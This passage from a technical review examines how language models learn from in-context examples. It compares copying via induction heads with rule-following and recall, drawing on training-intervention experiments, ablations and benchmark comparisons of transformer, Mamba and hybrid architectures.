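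The ordinary model's drop from 20.6% to 15.1% suggests that it had been getting some answers by repeating labels from the examples. But the second test also gives the masked model an unfair advantage. On a sentiment task with two labels, excluding the right answer means all five examples have the label that is wrong for the test input. A model that follows the examples too closely will repeat that label, while one that avoids repetition will tend to choose the other label, which is correct.

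The results on that task fit this explanation. When the researchers excluded the answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the masked model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. With the usual examples, the masked model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the masked model's accuracy on this task rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. The 7-point lead in the overall average is therefore not good evidence that the masked model learned tasks better.

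Word-form and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, because their examples rarely share an answer and excluding shared answers hardly changes the scores. The masked model did at least as well as the ordinary model on both kinds of task, and it formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition may help a little even here, because the model is less likely to return the input word unchanged, but that alone isn't enough to produce a correct past tense or translation.

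On most tasks, both models also did better with five examples than with one, so they were not relying only on knowledge from training.

Under the precursor hypothesis, abstractive learning depends on the phase change, so one would expect it to develop later, or not at all, in a model without one. In two further pairs of 1-billion-parameter runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked after about 1,600 steps (roughly 3.4 billion tokens), within the range that Olsson and colleagues reported for the phase change. The masked models showed no such rise. Yet in both kinds of model, accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose at about the same time.

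Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still formed in the masked model. Removing its function-vector heads reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, as in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations.

### The benefit of context without repeated pairs

The masked model's token-loss difference stayed near zero early in training and then became negative, so its loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Many more pairs have already appeared by the 500th token, and the model had no incentive to predict tokens that complete a repeated pair, so the higher loss doesn't mean that it had stopped using context.

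Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the measure using only positions where neither token could come from copying an earlier pair. On these tokens, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly, and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The masked model had lower losses at both positions.

The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues used to date the onset of in-context learning therefore comes mostly from repeated pairs. This is good evidence that copying supplies much of the benefit of context within one model, at least on text as repetitive as the Pile, but it doesn't give an exact share. The remaining tokens are probably harder to predict at the 500th position than at the 50th, because common pairs such as "of the" have usually appeared by then and are excluded. The recalculated measure may therefore understate the other benefits of context.

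### Why the validation loss overstates what copying is worth

At step 5,000, the loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the model with random masking and 3.76 for the masked model. The masked model's loss was about 1.1 nats per token higher than that of the other two, but this gap greatly overstates how much copying reduces the loss.

The masked model fails to copy and also learns to avoid repetition. Suppose that "the" follows "of" 30% of the time. A model that knows this but can't look back has a loss of 1.20 nats on every "the" after "of". The masked model trains on the first "of the" in a text but on none of the later ones. When "of" appears again, the training loss counts only tokens that haven't followed it before, so the model can lower that loss by treating "the" as very unlikely. If it gives "the" a probability of 1%, its loss on each later "the" after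 "of" in ordinary text is 4.61 nats, compared with 1.20 for the model that simply can't copy.

Another test provides direct evidence of this. The models read a passage of natural text twice. The masked model's accuracy on the second copy rose at first, because the model was getting better at predicting text in general, and then fell as training continued.

A rough calculation also suggests that the gap is too large. Repeated pairs make up 31.7% of the training tokens. If the proportion is similar in the held-out text and the whole gap falls on these pairs, the masked model was about 3.4 nats worse on each. That is almost as much as the 4 nats by which copying seemed to reduce the loss on rare tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's data, although most repeated pairs are common.

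Measuring how much copying contributes would require a model that can't look up earlier pairs but has still learned how often they occur. Masking the loss prevents the model from learning either the lookup or the frequencies.

### How much copying remained

The masked model still had one strong prefix-matching head and could copy to some extent. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, a single induction head was enough for 98% accuracy, so a small amount of induction might have helped the masked model learn other tasks.

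A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of tokens that were merely similar to an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss. Its accuracy on the random-copying test was 89% below the ordinary model's. Its average on the abstractive tasks was also lower, at 10.9% with the usual examples and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Abstractive learning may need some of the signal that this version removed, or the model may have had too few useful tokens to learn from. The random-masking control doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was matched to the milder version.

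The effects varied widely by task. The stricter model named capital cities about as well as the ordinary model (29.1% versus 29.6%) and translated better (7.9% versus 4.3%), but it got almost none of the sentiment questions right.

Masking also left much of the first half of the induction circuit, the previous-token heads, in place. Models also use information about the previous token for other purposes, such as putting together words that the tokenizer has split. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage in the masked models. Some version of this first step may therefore be necessary for few-shot learning even if copying is not.

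Previous-token information may also explain why some prefix matching survived. When Şahin and colleagues inserted this information from a partly trained model into one with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads seem to have a slight tendency towards prefix matching before any training.

The evidence comes from few runs and simple tasks. The main comparison used one pair of 1-billion-parameter models, and the two further pairs used different hardware and a different number format. Many scores were also low. The masked model got only 2.2% right on both antonyms and Polish translations. The pair with 2.8 billion parameters had a similar result on the usual tests, with 25.2% for the masked model and 23.0% for the ordinary one. These experiments show that simple abstractive skills can develop without the usual phase change, but not whether more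 demanding ones would.

### Adding practice at copying

The opposite approach is to train a model on extra copying examples and see whether few-shot learning improves. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) did this with a method called Bi-Induct, which inserts short synthetic snippets into the Pile. In one version, each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again. Other versions reversed the second copy or chose its direction at random.

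A snippet preceded half of the natural texts at the start of training, and this proportion fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size had the same number of training updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text. The table compares natural text alone with the forward-copying version, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Training | 14 standard benchmarks, % | 19 function tasks, % | Perplexity |
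|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | Natural text only | 22.7 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| 130 million | With copying snippets | 21.9 | 4.1 | 25.8 |
| 500 million | Natural text only | 23.6 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| 500 million | With copying snippets | 23.9 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| 1 billion | Natural text only | 24.2 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 1 billion | With copying snippets | 23.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

The snippets made little difference on the standard benchmarks. On the function tasks, taken from the collection Todd and colleagues used, the largest model did clearly better with natural text alone. The other two snippet versions scored 14.7% and 14.9% at that size. Perplexity was worse with snippets at every size, though the difference shrank from 0.17 nats to about 0.06 as the models grew.

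More practice at copying did not help with extractive tasks either. In these tasks, ten of the 19 function tasks, the model must pick a word from a list. On choosing the first of three words, the largest model scored 69.4% after natural text alone and 52.4% after forward-copying practice. Repeating a random sequence teaches a model to continue a match, but not to work out from examples which item to select.

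According to the abstract, the method reliably increased induction-head activity, but the detailed results support this only for the two smaller model sizes. In those models, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network, and the best snippet versions had one or two more of them. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had stronger induction heads and more of them, with 12 positive scores compared with 6 for the forward-copying version. The experiment is a weaker test at this size because the intervention did not produce the extra induction heads whose effect it was meant to measure.

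Sabry and Belz also disabled the head with the highest induction score in each layer. In the largest model trained on natural text, accuracy on the function tasks fell by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% when random heads were disabled. In the forward-copying model, the falls were 14.5% and 2.6%. They suggest that practice at copying spreads the work over more heads, so each one matters less. The smaller number of induction heads at this size doesn't fit that explanation well. The ablation also didn't exclude function-vector heads, so it can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms.

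Some of the harm may have come from losing natural text. Comparing the snippets with an equal amount of other synthetic text would show how much came from copying practice itself. Lindqvist and Orvieto's sentence repetition improved recall in linear attention but also worsened held-out loss. However, they repeated real sentences instead of random tokens.

### Changing the weight of natural repeats

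Another way to strengthen induction is to give more weight during training to repeats already in the text, without adding synthetic sequences. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning* on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers.

They chose the tokens by their estimated effect on the 16 heads rather than by a rule about pairs. For each token in the training data, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the amount by which each head could change without raising the loss. This gave 16 numbers per token. The second principal component of these numbers separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model. Tokens at one end of this component were mostly in repeated phrases, such as a biological term from its second mention onwards.

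The researchers then trained new models with the loss on the most strongly associated tokens weighted by zero, one, two or four, running each setting four times. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Normal training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of four often produced three.

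This supports HAPAX's finding that copying depends on a reward from repeated text. It also suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact masking rule, since the two groups chose tokens by very different methods. Removing these tokens also changed how the model's heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly specific to copying.

The results show that extra weight on natural repeats can strengthen induction in a small model. They concern the circuit, not few-shot learning, and such a small model would be a poor test of abstractive tasks. Wang and Murfet did not test whether the extra weight also works at the model size where Sabry and Belz's snippets failed.

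### Breaking up similar phrases

Earlier text can serve as an example for later text even without exact repetition. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template. For example, one medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". The years differ, but the first phrase suggests that the second will also end in a year.

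To find such pairs, they took a small GPT-2 model, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped with the last token of the later phrase:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to that last token, given the beginning of the later phrase, before and after the training step. A high $\alpha$ means that learning the earlier phrase improves prediction of the later one. To save computation, the researchers updated the model on groups of 128 earlier phrases at a time.

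In the highest-scoring pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. The tests covered nine tasks, including copying, verb forms and palindrome recognition, with 64 to 128 examples per prompt. The table shows how much few-shot accuracy above chance fell relative to models that continued training on clean text.

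| Tokens replaced with random ones | Average fall in few-shot performance |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that benefit from distant text but are not in similar phrases | 17.5% |
| Tokens in similar phrases, leaving repeated pairs intact | 37.9% |
| Tokens in similar phrases, including repeated pairs | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on 128 examples, models trained on broken-up phrases did about as well as those trained on text with random changes (62.4% and 62.1% for the largest model). Breaking up phrases had therefore not simply made the models worse at the tasks.

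The researchers replaced the highest-scoring share of phrases in both conditions, so when they spared exact repeats, they replaced other phrases instead. The difference between 51.1% and 37.9% therefore does not measure how much exact repeats contribute.

Surprisingly, performance on the copying task still fell by 81.8% even though the method spared exact repeats. Chen and colleagues conclude that models generalise between different kinds of similar phrase. The method may also be partly responsible, because it puts random tokens exactly where earlier text would have helped prediction, which trains the model to rely less on context. The control doesn't rule this out, because it makes random changes elsewhere, and those have a much weaker effect of this kind.

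### How the results fit together

HAPAX removed a training signal from repetition with little effect on abstractive tasks, while the experiment on similar phrases did a lot of damage. This may be because HAPAX masks only exact pairs. If "in 2013" has not appeared before, "2013" still counts toward the loss, and the model can still learn from the phrase's similarity to an earlier "in 2015". The stricter version of HAPAX removed more of this kind of similarity and reduced average accuracy, but it also removed much more of the training signal overall.

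The most likely explanation is that many kinds of recurring pattern teach models to use examples, and that exact repetition is one of the less important kinds for abstractive tasks. This also fits Sabry and Belz's results, because random snippets add exact repeats but no examples of a more general pattern.

HAPAX is the most informative of these experiments about the precursor hypothesis, because only it trained models from the start with less incentive to copy and then tested abstractive learning. Chen and colleagues started with trained GPT-2 models, which could already learn from examples, so their results are about keeping or losing that ability. Wang and Murfet measured whether induction heads formed, and Sabry and Belz increased copying practice instead of removing it. The HAPAX results make a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the phase change has to come first, unlikely for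 simple tasks in models of the size it tested.

Only one head in HAPAX's main 1-billion-parameter model ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, so at most one of its function-vector heads can have begun as an induction head that strong. The others might still have begun as weaker induction heads. Tracing their scores back through training, as Yin and Steinhardt did for the Pythia models, would show whether they did.

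## Tests of behaviour: copying against rule-following, and recall on general benchmarks

Few-shot accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is copying or following a rule, because the model can often get the right answer by repeating the one from the most similar example. To tell the two apart, researchers can leave the correct answer out of the examples, as Şahin and colleagues did, or write prompts in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers.

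### A test with made-up words

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with invented words in *From Copying to Composition*. In one prompt, "small" adds "-il" to a word, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows each ending on its own, then three of the four combinations. The model has to supply the fourth for a new word, "wug".

| | one | many |
|---|---|---|
| small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
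| big | zud-or-um | ? |

The rule gives "wug-or-nak". The nearest example is "zud-or-um", because it is also "big". A model that copies that example's endings will answer "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues drew new words, endings and missing combinations for every prompt, so no model could have memorised the answers.

They compared the probabilities of the copied and correct answers in 17 models. They also recorded how often the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations (25% by chance), and how often the model wrote the correct form without being given any options. The table shows some of the results.

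| Model | Copied answer's share of the two probabilities | Correct form ranks first | Writes correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size alone doesn't determine which answer a model prefers, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B followed the rule. Within the Qwen3 family, though, larger models did better. The amount of training probably matters too. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 7B still preferred the copied answer at that point in its training. But OLMoE, a related model, still preferred it after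 5 trillion tokens.

To find out what determined the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to particular parts of the prompt. Pythia 2.8B normally gave the copied answer about eight times the probability of the correct one. With the "-um" endings in the nearest example blocked, it gave the correct answer about 13 times the probability of the copied one. Qwen3 8B depended much more on the question, and switched to the copied answer when the word "many" in the last line was blocked.

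The Pythia models could use the question to some extent. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the requested word with one from a different question, the models wrote the newly requested form on 59% to 69% of prompts if that combination was already in the prompt. If it wasn't, they wrote the new form on at most 8% of prompts, while Qwen3 8B did so on 91%.

Following the rule still requires recall. To produce "wug-or-nak", a model has to retrieve "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many", then combine them. The test distinguishes copying a whole pattern from combining two smaller lookups. It counts against the idea that few-shot learning only repeats the most similar example, but recall could still be an essential part of few-shot learning.

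### From copying to the rule during training

Yang and colleagues ran the same test on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The model could repeat the new word after about 11 billion training tokens, and after about 224 billion it could write combinations from the prompt at least half the time. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word began to affect the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy on the missing combination passed 25% at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of prompts. At about 3.6 trillion tokens, the model wrote the correct form on 15% of prompts when given no options.

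The choice of threshold accounts for part of the delay between control and accuracy. A model that tends to choose the copied answer starts well below chance (25%), so it can improve for a long time before it reaches that level.

The order was similar in most, but not all, of the other training runs that ended above chance. In one older OLMo run, accuracy passed chance while control was still shifting back and forth. In a version of the task that used short codes instead of word endings, the two changes in OLMo-2 7B came at about the same time. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, the changes came together or accuracy changed first.

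Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens in their models. OLMo-2 7B needed at least 60 times as many tokens before the question influenced its answers more than the nearest example did. The models differ, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that forming induction heads is enough to produce rule-following.

#### Suppressing copying and practising the task

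Yang and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2-360M would follow the rule if copying were suppressed. They picked ten heads that favoured the copied answer and trained them not to attend to the nearest example's ending. The heads stopped attending to it almost completely, but the model still never wrote the missing form.

In a test on Pythia 2.8B, the researchers took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores on repeated random tokens and replaced their outputs with outputs from other prompts. The model's accuracy at choosing the next ending, given the correct beginning of the word, rose from 18% to 49%, so the induction heads had evidently been biasing it towards the wrong ending. But it wrote the complete missing form on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%, and its accuracy on combinations already in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

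Practice worked much better. The researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary text in which 3% of the material defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts. In the 360-million-parameter model, practice helped about as much when every requested combination appeared elsewhere in the same practice document, so the models didn't need practice on missing combinations specifically.

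Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to write the missing form nearly every time but showed no reliable gain on other tests of combining rules. Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that define a term and then ask about it did not improve its results on the made-up words. It did improve accuracy on two classification tasks when the class names in the prompt were made-up symbols, by 17.6 percentage points on TREC and 17.2 on DBpedia.

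### Few-shot learning as recognising a task

One rival account holds that the examples in a prompt help a model recognise a kind of text it already knows. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Biographies often give a nationality after a name. A model that has learned this pattern can infer from the first two sentences that the prompt follows it, then complete the third with "Polish" because it learned Curie's nationality in training.

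Xie and colleagues call the underlying pattern a *concept*. The prediction averages over all the concepts the prompt might reflect:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

Each example changes the second factor. If every example is three times as likely under the nationality pattern as under a rival pattern, five examples multiply the odds in its favour by 243. Xie and colleagues prove that if the concepts are distinct enough, the correct one dominates given enough examples, and the prediction becomes optimal. The proof has to account for prompts being unusual text, since biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

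Their main experiment used artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents both learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the hidden concepts. LSTMs have no attention heads, so this kind of few-shot learning doesn't require induction heads. Recurrent networks failed to learn in context in Chan and colleagues' experiment, but that task required looking up new, randomly assigned labels. Recognising a familiar task may require much less memory.

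The main objection is that the theory assumes the task is among the concepts behind the training data. Yang and colleagues invent a new set of endings for each prompt, so a model can't simply recognise that "big" means "-or". One could define the concept more broadly, as any text that defines endings and then uses them. But the model would then need to retrieve the right endings from the prompt, and recall could do this. Recall could also help identify the concept by matching the format of one example with another. The model might store the result compactly as a function vector.

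The theory also does not explain why larger models in the paper learned better from examples than smaller models, even when their training loss was the same.

### Few-shot learning as gradient descent

The other account treats the prompt as a small training set. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attention layers can do the equivalent of training a simple model on the examples while they process the prompt.

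Suppose that the prompt contains *N* pairs of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, and that a linear model predicts $y = Wx$. Training starts with $W = 0$ and takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the average squared error. The prediction for a new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

Linear attention computes the same sum if the inputs serve as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs 2 and 3, and $\eta = N$, the prediction for (1, 1) is 5, which is not one of the stored outputs. The prediction for (1, 0) is 2, the value stored with that key. Associative recall is the special case in which the query matches one key and is orthogonal to the others.

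Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces this solution. They used randomly generated regression tasks similar to those of Garg and colleagues (2022), with ten examples per prompt and ten numbers in each input. A trained linear attention layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. Averaging its weights with those of a hand-built solution didn't change the loss. With more layers, the trained models did better than ordinary gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs.

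These networks are very different from language models. Most of the experiments used attention without softmax, and each position already contained both an input and its output, which occupy separate tokens in ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that transformers first bring such pairs together, much as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit, and then learn from them. They suggest that induction heads may be a case of learning by gradient descent.

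The main objection is that success on linear regression doesn't show that language models use the same method for translation or for naming capital cities. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Recall is also harder to treat as a rival explanation under this account, because the same layer can retrieve a stored value or combine several into a new one.

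### How a few heads can determine a multiple-choice score

General benchmarks make recall still harder to isolate. Each question in MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, has four answers labelled A to D. The model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter, and only the first step requires knowledge of the subject.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found two heads in Llama-3.1-8B that do the second step. A *gather head* collects information about each option at the last token of its line. An *aggregate head* in the next layer attends from the end of the prompt to the correct option's line and retrieves that option's letter.

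Bick and colleagues removed the last 14 of the model's 32 layers and kept only these two heads in the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either head reduced this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. On six benchmarks scored on the full text of an answer, such as ARC and HellaSwag, accuracy stayed at 39% when either head was disabled, compared with about 69% for the full model.

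They conclude that MMLU scores depend more on retrieval than on knowledge. But an aggregate head can find the right letter only if the model has already determined which option is right. The low scores on the other benchmarks may partly reflect damage to the shortened model's ability to produce text. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) suggest in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that a model's output layer may be unable to read the representations at intermediate layers.

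Such a drop can't be divided between the two steps. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of four-option questions, finds the right letter for 90% of those, and otherwise guesses. It scores 65.5%. It would score 25% if it couldn't find the letter, and also 25% if it could find letters but knew none of the answers.

The results for the full Llama-3.1-8B are easier to interpret. Bick and colleagues used a synthetic key-value task to rank the model's 1,024 heads by importance for retrieval, then disabled the top 20.

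| Benchmark | All heads | Without 20 retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 45.1% | 29.2% |
| Six knowledge and common-sense tests | 68.5% | 64.8% |

The drop in the last row is small, so general damage is unlikely to explain the other drops. The size of the drop also depended on the answer format. On the same ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% in the usual version and from 84.3% to 49.3% in a conversational version in which the model writes its answer.

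To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to read numbers from the question and from its own earlier steps. One wrong lookup can spoil a solution even if the reasoning is sound. The drop therefore shows that the model needs these heads for the test, but it does not show that the heads do the reasoning. The same caution applies to the gains in mathematics and programming that Godey and Artzi got from a copy head.

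### Fixed-state, hybrid and attention models on benchmarks

MMLU's format has also affected comparisons between architectures. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then tested the models on three versions of MMLU, with five examples in each prompt:

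| Model | Options listed, answer is a letter | Options listed, answer is text | No options listed, answer is text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 28.0% | 29.2% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2% | 30.7% | 38.2% |

Without listed options, the three models scored about the same, so the fixed-state Mamba models apparently knew as much as the transformer. The Mamba models also did badly when the options were listed and the answer was text instead of a letter, so letters weren't their only difficulty. Seeing the options helped the transformer but lowered the Mamba models' scores.

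More training removed most of this difference. In a second set of runs on 3.5 trillion tokens, which also used larger batches and higher learning rates, the transformer scored 50.1% and Mamba-2 scored 48.7% when the answer options were listed with letters. A hybrid with four attention layers out of 56 scored 53.6%. It also beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests that Waleffe and colleagues used, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

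Mamba-2 still failed at looking up phone numbers. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, both Mamba models began to make mistakes when the phone book was longer than about 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion didn't fix this. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number. Giving the name before the phone book helped, but less than in Jelassi and colleagues' experiment with models trained specifically for lookup. MMLU requires a model to choose among four options, while a phone book contains many similar entries, so a fixed-state model can catch up on MMLU and remain much worse at recall.

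Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained separate Mamba-2 layers to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge and common-sense tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Putting back one of Llama's attention heads raised the MMLU score to 44%, and a second raised it to 50%, closing half of the gap. But Llamba-8B, a fully trained version of the same fixed-state design, scored 61% on MMLU without any attention heads.

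#### Newer comparisons

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) compares models with 374 million parameters trained on the same amount of data. Some of the fixed-state models beat the transformer on several benchmarks, but a model with softmax attention had the best average on six recall tests. One hybrid beat the standard transformer on those tests and came close to the best score.

*Olmo Hybrid* compares a transformer and a hybrid at a much larger scale, with about 7 billion parameters each. The hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens. The table gives scores after the main training run and after mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data.

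| Benchmark group | Transformer, main training | Hybrid, main training | Transformer, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

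The first two columns are the fairer comparison, because the hybrid had a slightly different data mix and larger batches during mid-training. In those columns, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple choice but behind on programming and question answering.

The hybrid's lead probably doesn't come from better exact lookup, since Li and Merrill found that it had almost no advantage on repeated text.

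### Finding information and using it

Even in a hybrid, recall depends on more than the attention layers. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid that uses Gated DeltaNet, eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. When they kept only the first 24 of its 32 layers, the model retained 94% of its above-chance performance on this task but 47% on knowledge and common-sense tests. As in Bick and colleagues' experiment, retrieval appeared suddenly at one attention layer, while performance on the other tests improved gradually with depth.

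The linear layers, however, determined which key that attention layer looked up. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on a prompt about one key, then inserted the output of the three linear layers just before the attention layer into a run on a prompt about another key. The model then gave the first key's value 99% of the time. Removing the earliest linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in all the hybrids they studied, even with every attention layer in place.

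Some uses of context don't seem to depend on exact recall. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models read a text, then erased either the stored attention keys and values or the recurrent state. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at finding items from the text when they had only the keys and values, but found none when they had only the recurrent state.

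The results reversed when the text was an instruction to answer only in French or another language. The models followed the instruction 70% to 80% as often as usual with only the recurrent state, but almost never with only the keys and values. In the second case, they could still name the requested language when asked, but they answered other questions in English.

Erasing part of the memory might have made the models behave in ways they normally don't, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first text in the language requested by the second.
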